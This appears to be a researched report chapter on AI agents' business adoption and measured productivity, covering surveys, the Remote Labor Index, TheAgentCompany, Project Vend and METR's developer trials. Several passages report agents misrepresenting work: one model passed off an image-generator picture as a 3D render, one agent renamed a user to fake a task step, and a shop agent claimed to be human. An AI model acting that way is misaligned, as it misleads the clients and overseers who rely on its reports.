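In August, Gartner (2025) made a second forecast that sounds much more optimistic, predicting that 40% of business applications would include agents for specific tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. This is compatible with the June forecast about whether companies keep using agents, because software companies can make agents available in their programs whether or not customers want them.

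### From any trial to the whole company

McKinsey, another consultancy, ran the most detailed survey of agents in 2025. *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 1,993 people at all levels of their organizations, collected between 25 June and 29 July. It defines agents as systems that can act in the real world and plan and carry out several steps of a workflow. The share of organizations using agents depended heavily on what counted as use.

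| What counts as use | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| At least experimenting with agents | 62% |
| Scaling agents in at least one business function | 23% |
| Scaling agents in any particular function, such as IT | 10% at most |
| AI of any kind fully deployed across the organization | 7% of those using AI |

"Scaling" means expanding the use of agents within at least one function, which is a fairly easy standard to meet. A company whose support department has gone from one agent to several might qualify. Most organizations that were scaling agents did so in only one or two functions. The last row covers all AI, but agents can hardly have been further along than AI as a whole. Technology companies were well ahead of the rest, with 24% using agents in software engineering, according to McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances*.

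Deloitte's forecast covered only companies that used generative AI, and 79% of McKinsey's respondents said their organizations did. Dividing McKinsey's figures on agents by that share gives about 78% of such companies at least experimenting with agents and about 29% scaling them somewhere. Deloitte was easily right if a pilot counts as deployment, and narrowly right if "deploy" means expanding use in at least one function. The forecast was wrong if "deploy" means using agents in a particular department, such as customer service or finance, because at most 13% of these companies did so in any one department.

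A year later, Deloitte (2025) made a more conditional forecast, saying the market for agents could reach $45 billion in 2030, but only if companies coordinated their agents properly. That forecast is much harder to score, because a disappointing market could always be blamed on poor coordination.

### Adoption rates of 18% and 78% in one country

McKinsey's respondents do not represent ordinary businesses. In its 2026 survey, 36% of them worked for organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, while about 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees. The US Census Bureau surveys firms of all sizes and gets far lower figures. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, compared its results with those of two other surveys from late 2025:

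- About 18% of firms used AI.
- About 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs.
- About 78% of the labor force worked at firms that used AI.

Much of the gap comes from how the surveys count large employers. Suppose a town has nine shops with ten employees each and a hospital with 910, and only the hospital uses AI. Only one employer in ten has adopted AI, but 91% of the town's employees work for an adopter, including hospital porters and cooks who have never used it. Allen also suggests that senior managers may feel pressure to report using AI, which would raise figures from surveys of executives.

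Only 12% of workers used generative AI every day in the week before the November survey, less than a third of those who used it at all. A company can therefore report using AI even if most of its employees rarely do.

None of these three figures is for agents alone. But agents are a kind of AI, so the Census result implies that no more than about 18% of American firms were using them at the end of 2025, if the owners and managers who answered knew what their firms were using.

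### The claim that 95% of pilots failed

*The GenAI Divide* (2025), from the MIT Media Lab's NANDA project, reported that companies had invested $30–40 billion in generative AI, yet "95% of organizations are getting zero return". Many people repeated this as a finding that 95% of pilots had failed, and some investors sold technology shares. Fortune (2025) objected that investors had misread the study as an indictment of AI as a whole.

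The evidence for such a precise number was thin. According to Virtualization Review (2025), the researchers examined more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organizations, and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences. An earlier article in Fortune (2025) reported a different sample of 150 interviews and 350 employees. The researchers did not choose companies at random in either version. If the successful 5% were a share of the 52 organizations, it would be two or three of them.

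It also matters whether the 95% refers to organizations or pilots. If 20 companies each ran 20 pilots and one pilot succeeded at each company, 95% of the pilots would have failed, but every company would have had a success. Fortune's early article described the successful 5% as pilots that achieved "rapid revenue acceleration", a demanding test for a trial. A pilot that saved a billing clerk an hour a day would fail it. Some pilots had also had little time to affect a company's accounts before the research ended in June 2025.

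NANDA also had a reason to favour its own diagnosis. It blamed the failures largely on tools that did not learn from their users, and it develops infrastructure for agents that can learn. The diagnosis may still be correct, and it resembles Karpathy's complaint about agents.

McKinsey's survey supports a milder version of the finding. About 39% of its respondents credited AI with some effect on their organization's operating profit, which is hard to reconcile with zero return at 95% of organizations. But most of that group put the effect at less than 5% of profit, and only about 6% of all respondents reported both a larger effect and "significant" value. Both studies asked about AI in general, so neither shows whether agents did better or worse than chatbots.

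### Did agents change what companies produced?

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides the best survey evidence on output. It reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

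This survey doesn't separate agents from other AI, which would have made a productivity gain hard to attribute to agents. A finding of no effect is much easier to apply to them. If a firm's AI as a whole left productivity unchanged, its agents probably did too, unless another tool did enough harm to cancel out their benefit.

Executives could also have missed small changes. They expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percent a year, which few managers could detect without careful measurement. But a gain that small would fall short of the material change that Altman thought possible.

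*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, offers more encouraging evidence. It found that firms using AI more broadly also performed better commercially, though this may be a selection effect, because firms already doing well have more money and staff to spare for new tools. Among firms that used AI, 66% used it only to help people with tasks, and 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, so most were doing little that resembled handing work to a digital employee.

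McKinsey repeated its survey between 4 May and 8 June 2026, with 1,719 respondents in 97 countries. Agents had improved a great deal by then, and McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that large companies were using them more. But the share of respondents who saw any effect on operating profit was about the same as a year earlier, at 37%, and the share reporting large gains was still about 6%.

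Individuals were much more positive, and 80% said AI had made them more productive. Some may be mistaken, as software developers were about their own speed in a 2025 trial. Real time savings can also fail to improve a company's financial results. An employee who finishes a report two hours early may spend the time on work that nobody is waiting for, or the report may wait a week for a manager's approval.

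One of McKinsey's 2026 questions did isolate the effect of agents on what companies make and buy. In response, 32% said their organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. Skipping one small feature was enough to count, and McKinsey did not ask whether the replacements worked well. The result is still better evidence for Altman's forecast than anything in the profit figures, although it came in 2026 and concerns the one kind of agent that was already doing well.

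In the surveys, executives at roughly one in ten firms reported some effect from AI. Altman's forecast about output may have come true in 2025 at a few of those firms, but the surveys give no reason to think it did anywhere else.

### Jobs and young workers

If agents had joined the workforce in large numbers, some employers should have needed fewer people, but few reported this. The Census Bureau asked American businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. From November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change (quoted in Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The answers had been almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

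Britain's statistics office, the ONS, found in June 2026 that 6% of businesses using AI to improve their operations said it had reduced their headcount, 1% said it had increased it, and 63% reported no change. Most of the others were unsure or thought the question did not apply. The ONS asked about several types of AI, including language models and image processing, but did not report agents separately.

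Managers have overestimated how quickly AI would reduce jobs. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organization's workforce within a year. In the 2026 survey, only 14% of respondents at organizations using AI said it had done so. Yet a larger share of the 2026 respondents, 39%, expected a decline over the next year. The earlier overestimate is a good reason to discount that forecast.

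In the Census working paper, firms that had built AI into more of their functions, or invested more in changing their operations, were more likely to report job cuts. Once the researchers accounted for this, employees' use of AI for individual tasks had no significant link to cuts. This fits the idea that companies save labor by reorganizing work around AI, but the paper does not report whether the firms that cut jobs were using agents.

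Total headcount can also stay steady even when employers change who they hire. In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers overall. The Banque de France reported in October that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others, with no discernible fall in total headcount. An employer can produce this pattern without dismissing anyone, by leaving junior posts empty when people move on.

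These studies cannot isolate the effect of agents either. They compare occupations by how much of the work AI might affect, not by which tools employers bought. The French comparison also begins more than two years before Operator, Deep Research or Claude Code went on sale, so part of the decline must have had other causes, perhaps including ordinary chatbots. The findings on young workers are a reason to take AI's effect on jobs seriously, but they are weak evidence that agents caused that effect in 2025.

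### Adoption by late 2026

Official figures show that business use of AI of all kinds rose quickly in 2026. In the United States, 24.6% of businesses used AI in the two weeks to 4 October, up from 17.3% in early November 2025, according to Census data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the share among firms with at least 250 employees averaged about 41% over six surveys.

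Comparisons over longer periods are unreliable because the Bureau keeps changing the question. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and reported adoption jumped when broader wording replaced this. Since 19 October 2026 it has asked about "Super Intelligence", the term that a White House order imposed, with a note that this used to be called AI. The first two versions listed both "virtual agents" and voice recognition as examples of AI, so a business that answered "yes" could have been using either.

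Other countries show similar growth from very different starting points.

| Country | Businesses using AI in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 55% | Up 17 points in a year |
| United Kingdom (at least 10 employees) | About 35% | Up from about 12% in September 2023 |
| Latvia | 18.5% | Up 6.3 points in a year |

The Finnish and Latvian figures come from Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) and the Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026), and the British figure comes from the ONS. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that adoption rose from 16% to 32% in a year in a separate British government survey. Businesses that adopted AI often made limited use of it, and only 10% of adopters in the ONS survey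 said they used it extensively.

McKinsey's 2026 survey is the best recent source on agents specifically, despite its bias towards big companies. In a year, the share of respondents who said they were scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% at large organizations and stayed at 22% at smaller ones. Deloitte's forecast of 50% by 2027 therefore looks achievable for large companies but doubtful for the rest.

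Gartner's forecast of cancellations has another year to run. The increase in companies scaling agents does not refute it, because a company can expand one project and cancel two others. Gartner was right that costs would be a problem for some, since about one in ten of McKinsey's respondents said costs had limited their organization's use of agents. But Gartner also argued, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 40% of agentic AI projects will be cancelled*, that the models of mid-2025 were too immature to pursue complex business goals on their own. Companies starting projects now have much better models.

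## Agents tested on whole jobs and freelance projects

Agents may have changed businesses' output so little because companies were slow to reorganize around them, or because the agents could not do the work. Researchers cannot easily tell these explanations apart with surveys, but they can with tests of whole jobs. They have given agents freelance projects, office tasks in a simulated software company, and a small shop to run. These jobs are closer to what Altman and Amodei described than fixing one bug or booking one table.

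### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, assembled 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for paying clients. The researchers came mainly from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. They recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work. Each project has a brief, any files needed, and the professional's finished product. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took 450 hours.

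The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio, architecture, game development and data analysis. Writing and programming, which language models do best, make up less of the index than of most agent benchmarks. The researchers also left out content writing because AI could already do many of those jobs, so the index is somewhat harder for AI than freelance work as a whole.

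Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the work they commissioned. A score of 1 means the client would not accept it, 2 means it is as good as the professional's, and 3 means it is better. The automation rate is the share of projects on which at least two of three judges give the agent a 2 or 3.

The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but two judges who each rejected 97% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are more reassuring. They reviewed every success, and when they judged 50 random projects again, they found no good work that the judges had rejected.

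### Redesigning an apartment

In one of the projects, a client wants a new bathroom and a furniture plan for an apartment. The client supplies a scanned floor plan, photographs of the bathroom and some extra measurements. The freelancer must produce six furniture layouts and three bathroom designs, each bathroom design with realistic images and the 3D model used to make them. For the chosen layout, the freelancer must also draw the lighting, electrical outlets and floor finishes. The scanned plan must be redrawn to scale as a clean file for architects' software.

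The agent receives the brief and the files and is told not to ask questions. It has to read the dimensions, trace the walls, build the bathroom in 3D, produce images of it and package everything in the right formats. One misread measurement can spoil the plan, the model and the images. A judge then compares the agent's files with the professional's, looking for faults that would make a client refuse the work, such as a missing layout or a wall in the wrong place.

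*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published by the Center for AI Safety in July 2026, tested newer models on this project. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but it had made it with an image generator. Its 3D model was misshapen, had no surface textures, and did not match the picture. Claude Fable 5 produced a more accurate plan and a more detailed model, but its work was still rejected because it fell short of what a client would accept.

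A judge can catch the fake picture only by inspecting the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge and adjusted it until its verdicts matched those of human judges on older models. On newer models it passed far too many projects, approving 17.9% of GPT-5.5's when human judges had approved 6.3%. A business that used one agent to approve another's work could likewise accept work that a person would reject.

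### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best agent in October 2025, Butterfly Effect's Manus, completed six of the 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. ChatGPT agent completed three and the weakest system, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed two, so the differences between agents were too small to mean much. The projects Manus completed were also cheaper than average, worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of the value of the whole set.

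The researchers sorted the faults in roughly 400 evaluations, counting some pieces of work under more than one heading:

- 45.6% were of poor quality, such as childlike drawings made of basic shapes.
- 35.7% were incomplete, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.
- 17.6% had corrupt, empty or unusable files.
- 14.8% were inconsistent, such as a house that looked different in each view.

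A human freelancer would notice most of these faults before sending the work. The agents often could not check their work, especially when that meant watching a video or playing a game. They did better on jobs that mainly involved text, sound or single images, such as reports, interactive charts, logos and sound effects for a retro video game. By the end of that year, agents matched the human score on OSWorld, but its tasks are far shorter than these projects.

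The scores hardly improved for months. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reported in June 2026 that the best agents still succeeded less than 5% of the time, but the article was out of date within weeks.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
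| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some of the July increase came from better working conditions. Agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a powerful graphics chip when needed. A second agent played a demanding client, checking the work against the brief and sending it back for changes. The spending limit also rose from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. The old limit had not held agents back, since the average attempt in 2025 cost only $2.34. They had stopped early because they mistook poor work for finished work, and the second agent made them continue.

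The Center for AI Safety has not measured how much each change contributed. But the model clearly mattered too, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 8.3% in July with much the same equipment as Fable 5, though Opus had a smaller budget.

The largest increase came with Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists it at 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. Fable 5.2's immediate predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%. A customer's choice of model therefore makes a great difference, and most of the leading models still fail about four projects in five.

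Among the agents tested in July, success rates did not fall as projects required more hours of a professional's time. Time horizons, which describe a model by the length of task it can complete, are therefore a poor measure of performance on this work. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music that a skilled person can write down quickly.

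### TheAgentCompany's simulated office

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests agents as coworkers, who have to find documents, use the office's software and get information from other people, whereas freelancers mostly work alone. It simulates a software start-up with its own websites for code, documents, project tracking and chat. Language models play the other employees, each with a name, a role and responsibilities. The 175 tasks come from software development, project management, finance, human resources and administration.

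Each task has several checkpoints, each worth a set number of points. In a finance task, for example, an agent might earn points for finding the right form, asking the finance director about an ambiguous rule, and entering the correct amounts. Programs check most of the results, and a language model grades those that are harder to define.

An agent gets full credit only if it passes every checkpoint. The researchers also calculate a score that includes partial credit:

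Score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0)

An agent that earns four points out of five therefore scores 0.4, and one that earns all five scores 1. The formula prevents an agent from scoring well by starting many tasks and finishing none.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in the researchers' 2025 results, completing 30.3% of the tasks and scoring 39.3% with partial credit. The nine-point difference is partial credit for the 69.7% of tasks it failed. The formula halves partial credit, so the agent must have earned only about a quarter of the available points on those tasks, on average. Most of its failures therefore fell well short of completion.

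Agents did better at programming than at administrative and financial tasks that many people would find easier. They also made some mistakes that few employees would make. One agent asked a colleague whom to meet next, received a name, and ended the task without contacting that person. Another could not find the right person in the chat program, so it renamed a different user to match. A pop-up welcome message blocked some agents from the company's documents.

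The researchers chose well-defined tasks so that programs could check them, which probably made the work easier than a normal week in an office. They did not test human employees, who would also have failed some tasks, so 30.3% is not a percentage of human ability. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea of a digital colleague that needs only occasional supervision.

### Claude runs a shop

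For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The job had no final deliverable. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company wanted to learn how a model would cope with running something in the real economy. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to choose stock, set prices and avoid going bankrupt. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers through Slack, according to Willison's *Project Vend*.

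Claudius lost money. Anthropic's employees persuaded it to give them discounts and to sell them tungsten cubes far below cost. At one point it wrote that it was a human wearing a blue blazer.

Anthropic used newer models for the second phase, which it described on 18 December 2025, starting with Claude Sonnet 4 and later moving to Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and suppliers, and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also added an agent to design and order merchandise and another, named Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive.

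The shop largely stopped having weeks with a loss, and it expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Its prices became higher and its delivery dates later, but both were more realistic.

Seymour Cash, the chief executive agent, was much less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it started, but it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which also cost the shop money. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic noted that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. The critic in the Remote Labor Index helped more, probably because it could check the work against a brief, whereas Seymour Cash had to judge whether a customer deserved a favour.

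Claudius remained easy to fool. An employee proposed a contract fixing the price of a large quantity of onions for delivery in January, and both agents were ready to sign until someone pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. In a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee got a colleague called Mihir declared the actual chief executive by making an unsupported claim about other people's votes.

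These customers were harder on the shop than ordinary ones, since many were trying to make it fail. By the second phase they had begun to tire of asking for discounts, which probably helped the shop's profits. Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions during the same period, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from Claude itself. People still delivered goods, filled the shelves, checked purchases and rescued the agents from bad deals.

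### Questions, revisions and half-finished work

The Remote Labor Index doesn't let agents write to the client about an unclear brief, as a freelancer normally would, although the researchers made sure that each brief contained enough information to do the job. This makes the test fairer but leaves out part of the work, because clients often don't know what they want until they see a draft, and a good freelancer knows what to ask. The index also excludes jobs that depend on talking to clients or working in a team, such as tutoring and project management. Completing all 240 projects therefore wouldn't show that an agent can work well with other people.

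In other ways the test is harsher than real work. If the apartment plan were excellent except for one misplaced door, a client would ask for a correction, while a judge might have to reject it. An agent also gets no credit for a draft that a professional could finish in an hour, even if the draft saved ten hours of work. The score measures whether an agent can replace a professional, so it is a poor measure of how useful the agent is to someone who can repair its work.

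Normal human performance would also be below 100%. Each professional's work counts as a success by definition because it sets the standard, but a second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes fall short of it. Nobody has measured how often, so 41.3% may be closer to an ordinary freelancer's score than it looks.

A client can also try an agent first and hire a person if it fails. On a $200 project, this saves money if the attempt and the checking cost less than $200 multiplied by the chance of success. At Manus's 2.5% success rate, the limit was $5, which a few minutes of checking would use up. At Fable 5.2's 41.3%, it is about $83. Trying an agent first has therefore become reasonable for many projects, provided that the client can recognize bad work and the agent costs nowhere near the $150 allowed for Fable 5.

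At the end of 2025, agents were far from able to do a coworker's job. Clients accepted their freelance work one time in forty, and an agent running a shop could be talked into appointing a new chief executive. By November 2026 the best model was perhaps two-fifths of the way to matching freelancers on self-contained projects, or further if ordinary freelancers would score well below 100%. Most of that progress had come since June. There is less evidence of progress on other parts of a coworker's job, such as asking the right questions, remembering earlier work and refusing a persuasive customer.

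## Measured and perceived productivity in METR's developer trials

The Remote Labor Index and other tests of whole jobs measured what agents could do alone, but most programmers who used coding agents in 2025 worked alongside them and generally thought this made them faster. METR tested this belief in a randomized controlled trial. Sixteen experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had saved them 20% of their time. A second trial, with better tools, suggested a speedup, but by then so many programmers disliked working without AI that METR could not measure the size of the effect.

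### 246 tasks and a coin toss

The first trial ran from February to June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

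Each developer listed work that the project needed, such as bugs to fix and features to add, in tasks of up to about two hours. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise, they could not use any generative AI. Another developer on the project usually reviewed the finished change, and the time spent on corrections counted toward the task's total.

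Because the developers described their tasks before the coin toss, a longer or more elaborate solution to the same bug did not count as higher productivity. Several earlier studies had counted lines of code or pull requests, which AI can increase without anyone getting more useful work done.

### Calculating the slowdown

The trial measured the percentage change in the time a task took:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

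If tasks take an average of 119 minutes with AI and 100 without, S is 19%, a slowdown. If AI halves the time, S is −50%.

A coin toss can give one side harder tasks, especially when there are only 246 of them. Imagine that the tasks with AI average 132 minutes and the others 100, a difference of 32%. But the developers had forecast that, without AI, the first group would take 110 minutes and the second 100. Tasks in the first group were therefore about 10% harder to begin with, and AI added only 20% (132 ÷ 110 = 1.2). The researchers made this correction with a regression:

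log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast for the task without AI, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. The effect of AI is S = e^β − 1. The raw averages gave a slowdown of 34%, while the regression, which adjusts for the forecasts, gave 19%. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so the data are consistent with a slight or a serious slowdown, but not with the savings that people expected.

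| Estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would be long, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecast and actual times. But they misjudged AI's effect on their productivity, and weeks of experience hardly changed their view.

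Screen recordings may help explain the gap between measured and perceived productivity. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They also spent slightly more time with no visible activity. Some said the work took less effort, which may well have made it feel quicker. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, which suggests it had benefits that the time measurements did not capture.

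### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found support for five. Several relate to how well the developers knew their projects. AI slowed them more on familiar tasks and helped more on unfamiliar ones. One developer, new to a feature of the version control system Git, thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. The projects were also large and complex, and developers said AI made odd changes in unrelated parts of the code.

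Much of what the developers knew was not written down. One explained that a line of code had to stay because of an unusual case involving older data, and that this was very hard to convey to the model. The same problem would arise with the customer in the calendar example whose software rejects files with two time zones.

The tools were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to the AI's code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the result and wrote the solution by hand.

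The remaining cause of the slowdown is overconfidence in AI. Nobody had to use it, so developers who judged its effect correctly would have stopped using it whenever it slowed them down, and it would not have slowed them down on average. They kept using it because they believed it helped.

These explanations are less certain than the slowdown itself because they rely on subsets of a small dataset. The slowdown remained when the researchers checked for faults in the trial. Developers who finished every assigned task were still slowed by 21%, and timing the work from screen recordings instead of the developers' own reports made almost no difference.

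Inexperience is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the slowdown, because only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. But the trial doesn't prove that they just needed training. The paper identified one developer with more than 50 hours of practice, who seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After it appeared, a second developer reported having had over 100 hours of practice before the trial. AI had slowed that developer down, and including both reduced the estimated benefit for experienced users to roughly zero.

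### Whose work the result describes

Sixteen experts working on mature projects are not typical programmers, and Becker and colleagues warned against treating them as such. Programmers who are starting a small project or working in someone else's code know less about it, so the AI is at less of a disadvantage compared with them. An earlier experiment, in which AI helped programmers finish a simple web server 56% faster, is therefore compatible with the slowdown METR measured.

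The trial's date matters as much as its setting, because developers finished most of the tasks in February and March 2025, when Claude Code was a new preview and the models that Willison found dependable were eight months away. The trial is good evidence against the claim that AI was already speeding up expert programmers when the forecasts for 2025 came out, but weak evidence about the end of that year. The researchers noticed that an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change for some of these projects unaided, but left out documentation or important tests.

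### The second trial and its missing tasks

METR (2026) began another experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
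| 10 who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 newcomers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the new intervals include zero, so neither result shows by itself that AI saved time. Still, the returning developers' interval overlaps with the one from the first trial only between 2% and 9%, so AI had probably become more useful to developers like them. The comparison is imperfect because six of the original sixteen developers are missing from the later group.

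Other writers have both overstated and understated this result. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) criticizes posts that present it as proof of an 18% productivity boost. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the original group's estimate as "essentially unchanged", although it went from 19% longer to 18% shorter.

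METR considers the data unreliable. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged some. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they did not want to do them without AI.

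Withholding tasks in this way can hide a large benefit. Take a developer with ten tasks. Six are routine and need an hour each, with or without AI. The other four would take three hours each by hand but only one with an agent. If many developers like this one took part, the trial would find the following:

| Tasks submitted | Time without AI | Time with AI | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 18 hours | 10 hours | −44% |
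| Six routine, two suited to AI | 12 hours | 8 hours | −33% |
| Six routine only | 6 hours | 6 hours | 0% |

The random assignment is fair in all three cases, but it cannot correct for tasks that developers never submit. Developers in METR's trials reported some extreme examples. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Agents also made tasks harder to time. Some developers told METR that when they did other work while an agent ran, they found it hard to report how many minutes they had spent on each task. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

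METR thought that the missing people and tasks were a minority, which limits how far their absence could have lowered the measured speedup. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the published data and estimated a speedup of 6% for the whole sample and 12% for tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and resembled those that had gained most, which raised the overall estimate to about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to raise the estimate, although tasks like the 20-hour one could raise it further.

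METR concluded that AI was probably speeding up developers by early 2026, and that its estimates of the speedup were more likely too low than too high. That is a reasonable reading, but it relies partly on what participants said, and the first trial gave good reason to distrust what programmers say about their own speed.

### Speed and value in METR's survey

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable respondents' work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

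People can give both answers honestly, because they do different work when they have AI. A researcher with a 40-hour week might spend 20 hours using AI to run experiments that would have taken 30 hours without it, and the other 20 using it to build charts and interactive dashboards that would have taken 90. That is 120 hours of work in 40, or three times the speed. But nobody would have spent 90 hours on the charts and dashboards without AI. If the team values them as much as 30 hours of experiments, the week was worth 60 hours of work without AI, or 1.5 times the value.

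Value is closer to what an employer cares about, but harder for an employee to estimate. METR had several reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to respond. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change.

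Respondents also put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, when most of the developers in the first trial were working more slowly with AI. That remembered gain is difficult to take at face value, even though the two groups did different jobs and a person can produce more valuable work without doing each task faster.

The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. This is consistent with a belief in large gains, but METR gave it little weight because answers varied widely and nobody had to pay.

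### Anthropic's staff and a trial without a control group

AI companies have relied on similar surveys of their own employees. Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people for each of its safety reports on Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and later polled 130 over Slack for its Mythos model. METR suspects that employees in such surveys think about how long their current work would take without AI. If so, their answers include the full time the dashboards would have taken, which exaggerates the gain.

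Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. His estimate is lower than the eightfold increase in code because people produce more of something when it takes less effort. The estimate depends on those assumptions and on the extra code being worth merging.

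METR's later assessment of Anthropic used better evidence than staff opinion. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, staffing figures, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. These figures describe the progress of a whole laboratory, which also depends on computing power and good ideas, so they don't measure how much faster any one employee works.

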